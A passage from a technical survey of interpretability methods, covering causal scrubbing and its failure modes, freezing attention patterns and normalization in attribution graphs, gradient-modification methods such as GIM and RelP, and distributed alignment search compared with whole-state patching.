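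Scrubbing preserves some correlations because the draw for $D$ fixes the truth values of both $A$ and $B$, so each pair of values occurs as often as it does in the dataset. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that the draws are otherwise as random as possible, in the sense that scrubbing samples from the highest-entropy distribution among all those that give each high-level variable its usual combinations of inputs.

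### One shared input or independent draws

A hypothesis leaves open whether its irrelevant parts should all take values from the same input. By default, Redwood Research samples one network input to set all the irrelevant inputs to a given component, and samples separately for each component. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual input for every irrelevant path in the network.

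The appendix to "Causal Scrubbing" argues that a component's irrelevance should not depend on how researchers write the graph. Take an irrelevant component that always outputs 0, and rewrite it as two components that output $x$ and $-x$. If both receive the same input, their outputs still add up to 0. If their inputs are drawn independently, they might output 5 and -2, which add up to 3. The hypothesis might then pass before the rewrite and fail after it, even though the network is the same. This argument adds to the ones about averaging and cancelling paths in the previous section.

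Independent draws allow more combinations of swaps, so they test a more specific claim. They also make it easier to work out which correlations remain. But the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that drawing separately for every component is not well defined, for the same reason that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give. It also suggests that inputs to the scrubbed network should keep some of their usual correlations, but leaves open which ones matter.

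Independent draws can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Suppose an irrelevant component adds random noise with variance 1, and a researcher splits it into two equal halves. If both halves come from the same input, the variance stays at 1. If they come from independent inputs, it falls to 1/2, and the scrubbed network may perform better than the real one simply because it has less noise.

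### Loss recovered

A scrubbed loss is hard to interpret alone, so researchers place it on a scale between the original network's loss and a baseline:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed network only matches the baseline. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%.

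The usual baseline pairs the network's outputs with randomly shuffled labels, which represents the hypothesis that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs. For a confident network, this baseline has a much higher loss than an uninformed guess, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A scrubbed network can therefore recover a high percentage of the loss and still perform poorly.

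### The bracket classifier

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The network has three layers of two heads each and is right on 99.99% of random sequences. The researchers already had an explanation from earlier work. A balanced sequence has equally many opening and closing parentheses, and the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones when the sequence is read from the right.

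They expressed the explanation as three claims:

- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks the nesting depth. Only these three heads matter for the output.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first position, where head 0.0 has written the proportion of opening parentheses.
- Head 2.1 combines a separate depth check from every position.

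| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Which heads matter and what they check | 93% |
| The same, plus the source of the count | 88% |
| The same, plus the source of the depth check, without the source of the count | 84% |
| All three claims | 72% |

A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, which can make previously harmless errors matter. The full hypothesis mixes up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of them for head 2.1. If that head detects evidence of an imbalance at any position, it classifies the whole sequence as unbalanced. Even if only 2% of draws carried misleading evidence, about 55% of runs with 40 independent draws would include at least one misleading draw.

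The percentages make the hypotheses look better than the losses do. The original network's loss is 0.0003, the shuffled baseline's is 4.30, and the full hypothesis gives about 1.2. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance would give a loss of 0.57 and score 87% on the same scale, above two of the four hypotheses. The scores are still informative, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. But they don't measure how much of the explanation is true.

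A wrong feature can score well if it correlates with the right one. When the researchers left out the check on the first parenthesis, the claim about the three heads still recovered 88%. They could tell that something was missing only by comparing this result with the later 93%.

The experiment also showed that independent draws can reduce noise. An early version of the depth claim recovered 77%. Splitting the input at each position into four separately drawn terms raised this to 84%, even though the new claim was more specific. The researchers did not count the increase as support, because the extra draws had reduced the effect of some of the misleading evidence.

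### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tests the standard explanation of induction on a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later studied with path patching. The researchers cut off each web text at a token where copying what followed an earlier occurrence tends to help predict the next token. They paired each text with another random text, which supplied all the values that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

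The model's loss was 0.160. Taking the outputs of both induction heads from the other text raised it to 0.213, which served as the baseline. The first hypothesis was the familiar one that the induction heads read queries and values from token embeddings and keys from the previous token head. The researchers tested each input separately and then all three together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
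|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of the four as attending only to the current token, and restrict the previous token head again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
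| Add a rule for when the previous token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard explanation, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. This fits a head that needs the right query, key and value together to copy the right token, so the separate scores multiply. Testing the inputs only separately would have made the standard explanation look much better than it is.

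The fall from 91% to 86% is not a step backward. Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. These copies have the same embedding, so the heads write nearly what they would write if they attended only to their own position. To test this, the researchers rewrote each head's output $a$ as

$$a = b + (a - b),$$

where $b$ is what the head would write if it attended only to the current token. They computed $b$ from the real text and took $a - b$ from the other text. The query score barely moved, from 98% to 97%, which supports this simpler description of the heads. Most of the overall drop came from the keys, where the restriction on the previous token head had returned.

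These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 28.2% to 73.5% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained by path patching, because their data covered every token and they measured absolute changes in loss.

In all but the last of these hypotheses, the high-level variables pass on everything they receive. The procedure therefore never exchanges two "equivalent" values of a relevant component, and those scores provide little evidence about what the components compute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as this special case of scrubbing, which needs only two inputs per run. The last, stronger hypothesis sorts positions by whether the previous token head should attend as usual, and the procedure may take the head's attention at a position from any text in which that position is of the same type. The bracket experiment uses such swaps throughout.

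### Results on other networks

Variengien, who worked on the original IOI study, later applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit. He gave paths in the circuit the correct prompt and all other paths a prompt with the same template but random names. He left the MLPs on every path unrestricted because the original study had not tried to explain them. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators at Redwood Research, called the IOI results mediocre.

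In the same retrospective review, Shlegeris still considers scrubbing the most reasonable way to measure how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. He thinks few people adopted it because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. The team stopped working on interpretability partly because of its own negative results. A reply to the review cites better results on very small networks, including one that does modular arithmetic.

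Researchers have adopted resampling, which replaces a component's value with its value on another input, more widely than the full causal scrubbing algorithm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to replacing values with averages.

The full standard remains hard to meet, even in networks trained to be interpretable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, zeroed as many as about 999 in 1,000 of a transformer's weights and extracted small circuits for simple Python tasks. They report that these circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Tests that resampled the parts outside a circuit were much harder to pass than tests that fixed those parts at their averages.

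Gao and colleagues also tested whether the exact strength of an activation matters. If a neuron only signals whether a variable contains a string, all its "yes" values should be interchangeable. The researchers forced every component in each circuit to take one of two values and measured the loss. This worked for some tasks but not others. One neuron in a circuit that counts brackets takes three meaningful values: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. A hypothesis that gave this neuron only two values would fail, even though the neuron is easy to understand.

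### False hypotheses that pass

A good score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, and some failures result from how causal scrubbing works. If a high-level model keeps every detail of the input in every variable, the only permitted swaps are between identical inputs. These swaps change nothing, so the hypothesis scores 100% without explaining anything. Redwood Research intends the method to check an explanation, not to judge its simplicity, so researchers have to compare how specific hypotheses are as well as how they score.

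The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* suggests a possible way to measure specificity. It shows that the entropy of the draws equals the entropy of the final high-level variable plus the information that all the variables discard. For example, a variable that is True if either of two independent, equally likely conditions holds takes in 2 bits and outputs 0.81, so it discards 1.19 bits. One option is to limit how far a hypothesis may reduce the entropy, but this idea is undeveloped.

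Averaging creates another problem, because increases and decreases in error can cancel. Suppose a network adds several digits and a last number that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A false hypothesis treats the last number as irrelevant. Half of the random replacements leave that number unchanged, so the error stays at 2. A quarter change −1 to +1 and raise the error to 4, and a quarter change +1 to −1 and lower it to 0. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

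Comparing losses example by example exposes this mistake, since the error changes by 2 on half of the examples. Comparing the network's outputs before and after scrubbing would also expose it. *Causal scrubbing* compares average losses instead because a stricter comparison forces researchers to explain noise that has no overall effect on performance. A discussion below the appendix adds that even matching outputs don't guarantee that a hypothesis captures the full mechanism. If a network computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$, a hypothesis that mentions only one of the three terms can reproduce every output but miss the other two.

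Scrubbing also can't distinguish between two descriptions of a single component that have the same input-output mapping. For positive numbers, "$x_0 > x_1$" and "$1/x_0 < 1/x_1$" always agree, so they permit the same swaps. The remedy is to specify the intermediate steps. For example, a network might compute $x_0 + x_1$ and then add $x_2$, while the hypothesis is that it computes $x_1 + x_2$ first. Both orders pass as descriptions of the whole network. But if the hypothesis assigns $x_1 + x_2$ to the component that computes the first sum, scrubbing can run that component on an input with the same $x_1 + x_2$ but a different $x_0 + x_1$, which makes the total wrong.

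Two features are also indistinguishable if they always occur together in the dataset. Naming more steps doesn't help in that case, so researchers need new examples in which one feature occurs without the other.

Some properties are so rare that only one text in the dataset has them. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about a text with a certain first name at three given positions and a certain last name at three others. If no other text in the dataset has this property, resampling can only return the original text, so the hypothesis goes untested. Researchers can instead construct new inputs with the property.

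Continuous features cause a similar problem, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. A generalized version of scrubbing would swap similar values more often than distant ones. Redwood Research experimented with this but had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses.

### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Some false hypotheses score well because the swaps bring in useful information. *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a network has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which is a scrambled version of the number. The network can't compute the hash. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" earns 0 in either mode. The network guesses in easy mode and says "I don't know" in hard mode.

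The false hypothesis is that the network guesses in easy mode but gives the right answer in hard mode. When the reference is a hard input, scrubbing draws another input that, under the hypothesis, should produce the right answer. Half the time, it draws an easy input on which the network happens to guess that answer, which earns 10 points. The average score in hard mode rises from 0 to 5. In easy mode it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. The overall score rises because scrubbing under this hypothesis uses the correct answer to select the input, but the gain is counted as the network's performance.

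The appendix proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes much. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. Hard inputs could then replace only other hard inputs, the network would again decline to answer, and the average would return to 0.25. In the bracket experiment, an adversary could require the four separately drawn terms to come from one input, which would bring the score back to 77%.

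Adding distinctions does not expose every error. In the example with the last number, any further division of the inputs still leaves as many harmful changes as helpful ones within each group, so the average error stays at 2. A stronger adversary could choose the worst permitted swap. If it always inserted +1, the average error would rise to 3, showing that the number matters.

Another unsolved problem with the proposal is that the adversary may want to rewrite the network's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and there is no general method for combining the two. According to the appendix, probably no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, and it describes a passed test as an argument that later evidence could overturn.

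### Scrubbing, interchange interventions and local consistency

A third approach, locally consistent abstraction, checks each step of an explanation separately. It resembles the mechanism-level abstraction of Lorenz and Tull. For every high-level variable $X$, there must be a map $\tau_X$ from the matching component's values to values of $X$. If $p$ is the set of values that the component reads, $g_X$ is the network's calculation and $f_X$ is the high-level one, the condition is

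$$f_X(\tau(p)) = \tau_X(g_X(p)).$$

Computing one step in the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then computing the step in the high-level model. Researchers can learn the maps for intermediate variables, but the output must translate to itself. In the version compared here, the values $p$ come from ordinary runs.

The next table compares this condition with scrubbing, which is scored by average loss, and with Geiger and colleagues' comparison of outputs under interchange interventions.

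| Explanation | Scrubbing | Geiger and colleagues' test | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly assigns the whole input to every component | Passes | Can fail | Fails |
| Omits one of two identical components whose outputs the network averages | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Invents a calculation that has no effect on the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Omits an input whose effects cancel in the average loss | Passes | Fails | Fails |

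A small network that adds two numbers illustrates the first row. Component $A$ holds $x_1$, component $B$ holds $x_2$, and the output is their sum. The false explanation is that each component holds both numbers and the output adds the two that $A$ holds, so scrubbing allows no swaps. But copying $A$ from a run on (5, 6) into a run on (1, 2) gives 5 + 2 = 7, while the explanation predicts 11. Local consistency fails because no map can recover both numbers from $x_1$ alone.

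When two components are duplicates, an explanation that mentions only one passes the local test, because the copies always agree on ordinary runs and either one predicts their average. It fails the other two tests, which make the copies disagree. Leaving out the second copy is acceptable if the explanation only has to describe a real mechanism sufficient for the output, but not if it has to cover everything that contributes to the output. An explanation that includes an invented calculation fails the local test and passes the other two, because only the local test examines intermediate values.

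Causal scrubbing expands the network into a tree, so it can mix more inputs than swaps in the original graph allow. This can expose errors that the other tests miss, but the number of computations can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. A single interchange intervention or a full set of local checks takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network.

The tests also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. The local error at each step is tiny. But a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations give completely different answers, and the explanation would fail an output comparison.

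## Freezing attention patterns and normalization

A swap upstream of an attention head can change which positions the head reads, the information it carries from them, or both. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues used it, freezes the head's whole output, which blocks both changes. Researchers can instead freeze only the attention pattern, which determines the positions the head reads, and recompute the information it carries. They often freeze part of layer normalization at the same time.

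### What becomes linear and what disappears

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ after normalization. Leaving out a constant scaling factor and the encoding of positions, a head at position $i$ computes

$$a_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

The first formula scores each position the head can read by comparing a query from position $i$ with a key from position $j$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key weights. The second is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The third adds up what the head reads, with $W_{OV}$ combining the head's value and output weights.

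If we hold the weights $A_{ij}$ constant, the output is a fixed weighted sum of the $x_j$. Normalization is still nonlinear, because it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size. Holding that denominator constant makes this step linear too. A transformer with only attention layers then becomes a linear function of its token embeddings, so the effects of separate changes add up.

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two positions with values 4 and 0. An upstream swap raises the first value from 4 to 8 and its weight from 0.5 to 0.75.

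| Pattern | Values | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0 |
| Base (frozen) | Changed | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 2 |
| Changed | Base | 0.75 × 4 = 3 | 1 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.75 × 8 = 6 | 4 |

Freezing the attention pattern leaves 2 of the full effect of 4. Changing the pattern alone produces 1 of the missing 2, and the other 1 is an interaction that appears only when the pattern and the values both change.

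If a swap changes only the attention scores, freezing the attention pattern hides the swap's entire effect. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit are close to this case, because they influence the name movers through the name movers' queries. If the name movers' patterns were frozen, the S-inhibition heads could hardly affect which name gets copied.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) froze both attention patterns and normalization to build attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrived at a particular token. They studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

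Most of the nodes are features, which are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept that a person can name. The researchers found them with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

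For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues closed the remaining gap by adding error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also fixed the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. The resulting network reproduces the model's activations and output exactly. Its edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

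where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s input with respect to that activity. A feature with activity 3 and a slope of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The contributions from all incoming edges add up to the input of $t$, which is possible only because everything nonlinear between the features stays constant. Pruning then removes about nine in ten nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%.

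The error terms guarantee the exact match on the prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore strengthened or weakened features in the real model and compared the results with the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change and much worse many layers later.

They also describe many prompts for which freezing attention makes the graphs essentially useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", so it shows that the model copied the name but not how the model found it. If induction heads find the name, they do so through the attention scores, which the graph leaves out.

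Later work has kept this restriction. *DifFRACT* (2026) treats attention weights as constants when building attribution graphs for an image generator, and leaves the question of what causes those weights to future research.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap by splitting up the score before softmax. The score multiplies something from the query position by something from the key position. If each position's stream is a sum of features, multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

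$$a_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m\, g_n\, u_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Here $f_m$ and $u_m$ are the activity and direction of a feature at the query position, and $g_n$ and $v_n$ are those of a feature at the key position. The terms sum exactly to the score. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, but a few may dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these interactions are quite sparse, with one pair in its example much stronger than any other.

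The researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. Kamath and colleagues found features of the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, to avoid tracing the huge number of paths between distant layers. They could then split the attention part of each edge into one contribution per head. The disadvantage is that effects through MLPs, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are.

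For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried the name to the second "Aunt" seemed to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had marked the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by copying information from the "Aunt" before it. The attention scores of these earlier heads came mainly from a "first name" feature on "Sally" paired with a feature for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the preceding word.

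Kamath and colleagues then changed the strength of the aunt-or-uncle name feature on "Sally", but only where selected heads used it to compute their scores. Removing the feature made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally", but they had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to do so, which freezing prevents. The smaller number is therefore enough only when the other heads can't redirect their attention.

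The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the important edges started from fairly generic features on "banana", so the features alone didn't explain the difference. But different heads carried these edges. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries switched the answer from "Yes" to "No".

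A position's score only partly explains how much attention it receives, because positions compete for attention. If the score for "Sally" rises from 2 to 4 and every other score also rises by 2, the attention pattern stays the same. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for all positions but cannot automatically find which competing positions matter. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) address the same question without a replacement model or patching. They use a single forward pass to find the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token.

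### Replay and freezing in a persuasion circuit

Researchers can also test directly whether an upstream change works by redirecting attention. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but change their answer when given a persuasive passage. Llama-3 8B switched to a wrong answer in 46.65% of the cases it had answered correctly without persuasion.

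In each of four models, Sun and colleagues identified one or two "decision heads" that strongly affect the model's choice. They first copied each head's whole output from a run without persuasion into a run with persuasion. They then copied only the head's attention to the answer list and left its values unchanged. The next table shows how many percentage points each swap added to the probability of the correct answer.

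| Model and head | Whole output | Attention pattern only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, 17.24 | 47.28 | 42.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B, 29.11 | 65.72 | 56.87 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 18.19 | 36.42 | 27.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, 24.29 | 28.36 | 19.93 |
| Qwen3 4B, 24.31 | 36.10 | 28.16 |

The attention pattern alone accounts for 70% to 89% of the whole head's effect, so persuasion works largely by changing which option these heads copy. The averages cover only questions where persuasion succeeded and the model clearly preferred one answer in each run, so they don't describe cases where persuasion failed.

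The next experiment asked what redirects the decision heads. For each persuasive passage, Sun and colleagues made a control that replaced the name of the wrong answer with a phrase such as "a person". They swapped the output of one earlier attention layer at a time between the two versions, at the tokens of the answer options. This changed the answer, but the change could have travelled through the decision heads' patterns, through their values, or around them. A pair of tests separates the patterns from the rest:

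- In the replay test, the researchers record the decision heads' patterns during the upstream swap and insert them into a run without that swap.
- In the freezing test, they make the upstream swap but hold the decision heads' patterns at their values from the untouched run.

Both tests change or freeze the patterns only at the last token, and both use values from the current run. Replay measures how much of the effect the new patterns can produce alone, and freezing measures how much remains without them.

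The two tests can attribute different shares of the effect to the attention pattern. In the earlier numerical example, the full effect is 4. Replay produces a change of 1, a quarter of the effect, while freezing removes 2, or half. The shares differ because only the freezing test includes the interaction between pattern and values.

In the persuasion study, replay reproduced much of the upstream effect and freezing suppressed much of it. Sun and colleagues plot these results across layers but do not give an overall percentage for either test. They ran the swaps in both directions between the persuasive version and the control. They also repeated the tests on a few other heads from the middle layers. Those heads alone usually accounted for less of the effect than the decision heads, and the two groups together generally accounted for more. Replay and freezing together give stronger evidence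 than either alone, because they show that the new patterns are enough to produce much of the change and that much of the change depends on them.

### How softmax and normalization compensate

Freezing is also useful when recomputing a step would hide a component's contribution. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens inside a single attention head. Suppose the head's attention weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher removes the first score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing the second score instead has the same result. Removing both moves the weight to the third position and changes the output to 0.

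This is an OR relationship like that between a name mover and its backups, but it needs no backup head. It also affects gradients. If $z$ is the model's output, the slope with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = A_j\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_j} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k}\right).$$

The bracket is the benefit of attending to position $j$ minus the attention-weighted average benefit over all positions. If every position that gets attention is equally useful, the difference is zero. Attribution patching would then assign no credit to the upstream components that produced the query and keys, even if the output depended on attending to those positions.

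Edin and colleagues looked for this in trained models by removing a head's two largest scores, separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate ones. They estimated these effects from the head's weighted sum instead of rerunning the rest of the model, so later components could not also compensate.

Normalization can hide effects in a similar way. Suppose one component writes 3 to the first coordinate of the stream, another writes 4 to the second, and normalization divides by the length of the vector, which is 5. A later component that adds the two coordinates gets 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If we remove the second component and recompute the length, it falls to 3 and the later component gets 1. If we freeze the length at 5, the later component gets 0.6. The measured drop is 0.8 with the length frozen but only 0.4 with it recomputed, because dividing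 by the smaller length amplifies the first component's contribution.

### Changing only the backward pass

Some methods leave the forward pass alone and change only how they calculate gradients. GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, makes three changes:

- It recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly.
- It treats the normalization denominator as a constant.
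- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations, such as a query and a key.

The first change weakens the cancellation in the softmax formula. If the scores in the three-position example are 5, 5 and 0, the third position has a weight of 0.003. At temperature 2, which Edin and colleagues used, its weight is 0.039. This position has a different value from the other two, so the slope for the first score becomes more than five times as large.

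To test the resulting importance scores, Edin and colleagues replaced input tokens in steps and measured the average relative change in output. Replacing the highest-ranked tokens first should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and replacing the lowest-ranked first should change it little (sufficiency). The next table gives both scores on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. It compares GIM with ordinary gradients multiplied by the input and with AttnLRP, an earlier method that also changes the backward pass.

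| Model | Ordinary gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.31 |

GIM does much better than ordinary gradients in all three models. It does only slightly better than AttnLRP in the Llama models, and worse than AttnLRP in the small Qwen model. Across the six datasets, the temperature change helped most models but sometimes hurt the Qwen model, and Edin and colleagues don't know why. They also can't show that the gains come from correcting for compensation, since a higher temperature changes the gradients in other ways too.

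Relevance patching keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the replacement from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit for an output backward through the network. *RelP* treats attention weights and normalization denominators as constants. Each MLP's activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a fraction $\Phi(x)$, and it holds that fraction constant too, which gives the average slope between 0 and $x$ instead of the slope at $x$. For the GELU function at $x = -1$, the average slope is 0.16 and the local slope is −0.08. A patch that moves the input from −1 to 0 raises the output by 0.16, as the average slope predicts, whereas the local slope predicts a decrease.

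On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with exact activation patching, which lets everything downstream respond. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Relevance patching needs no more passes through the network than attribution patching. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated sizes are accurate, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

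### Matching the freeze to the question

Whether to freeze depends on which responses belong to the effect a researcher wants to measure.

| Question | Attention patterns | Normalization denominators |
|---|---|---|
| What do the heads pass on, given where they look? | Freeze | Freeze |
| Does an upstream change act by redirecting certain heads? | Compare freezing and recomputing those heads' patterns | Recompute |
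| What can certain heads do when others can't redirect their attention? | Freeze the other heads' patterns | Recompute |
| How would the model behave without a component? | Recompute | Recompute |

Freezing attention patterns is suitable for tracing the name once the model attends to "Sally", but it removes the mechanism being studied if the question is why the model attends to "Sally" rather than another word.

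Researchers also disagree about what importance means for redundant components. Edin and colleagues use Pearl's example of a firing squad to argue that two equivalent positions should both get credit. If two soldiers fire fatal shots at once, both are responsible, even though either shot alone would have killed the prisoner. They would give no credit to a component that starts to contribute only after another has been removed. This standard is reasonable for explaining the original run. But for someone deciding whether to delete a component, the small effect of removing it is the right measure, because softmax, normalization and the backup heads will also respond in the edited model.

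## Learned subspaces compared with swapping the whole state

A single activation vector usually carries several variables, so copying all of it from the source run brings in more than the variable under test. To swap only that variable, a researcher must find the part of the vector that holds it and leave the rest at its base value. Methods that learn this part from data often find one where a swap changes the output more than swapping the whole vector does.

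### Variables spread over several neurons

Early interchange interventions assumed that each high-level variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, see no reason to expect this, and they show with a tiny network how the assumption can fail. The network decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

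$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The network outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping $x_1$ in the high-level model changes the output to True. But copying $h_1$ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs False. Copying $h_1$ fails because $h_1$ contains only part of $x_1$, mixed with some of $x_2$.

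If we rotate the two neurons' values back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network answers True.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. For one variable and one site, it works like this:

1. Run the base and source inputs and store their states at the site, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
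2. Multiply both states by a rotation matrix, which expresses them in new coordinates.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base state with those of the source state.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network on it.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights do not change.

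If the columns of $P$ are the $k$ directions that the swapped coordinates measure, the new state is

$$h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

The matrix $PP^\top$ keeps the part of the change that lies in the chosen subspace and drops the rest. If the subspace is the whole space, the formula gives $h_s$, so the method reduces to whole-state patching, which has no learned parameters.

The formula also holds the remainder of the vector fixed at its base value, although the remainder changed along with the swapped part in the source run. The remainder is therefore a bypass inside a single state. In path patching, the researcher chooses what to freeze, whereas DAS trains the split to make the output match the prediction as closely as possible.

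On a small network trained on the hierarchical equality task, DAS reached 100% IIA for both equality variables. It also reached 100% on a language inference task where the variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Unlike the subspaces for the equality variables, however, the one learned for entailment split further into one part for each word, so the network was storing the two words and not the relation between them.

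Later in 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied an extended version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to say whether a price fell within a given range. They found an alignment between the model and two true-or-false variables, one for each end of the range. This was an early sign that the method could work on a large language model, but it predates the comparisons with whole-state patching below.

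### When a part has more effect than the whole

On CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for copying the whole state. DAS may score higher because it isolates the variable from interfering information, but Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the same gap can arise without cleaner isolation.

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the change in the state, and let $w$ be the slope of the output with respect to the state. To first order, meaning that we ignore curvature, the effect of copying the whole state is $w^\top\Delta$. Splitting the change into a subspace and its orthogonal remainder splits the effect as well:

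$$w^\top\Delta = w^\top PP^\top\Delta + w^\top(I - PP^\top)\Delta.$$

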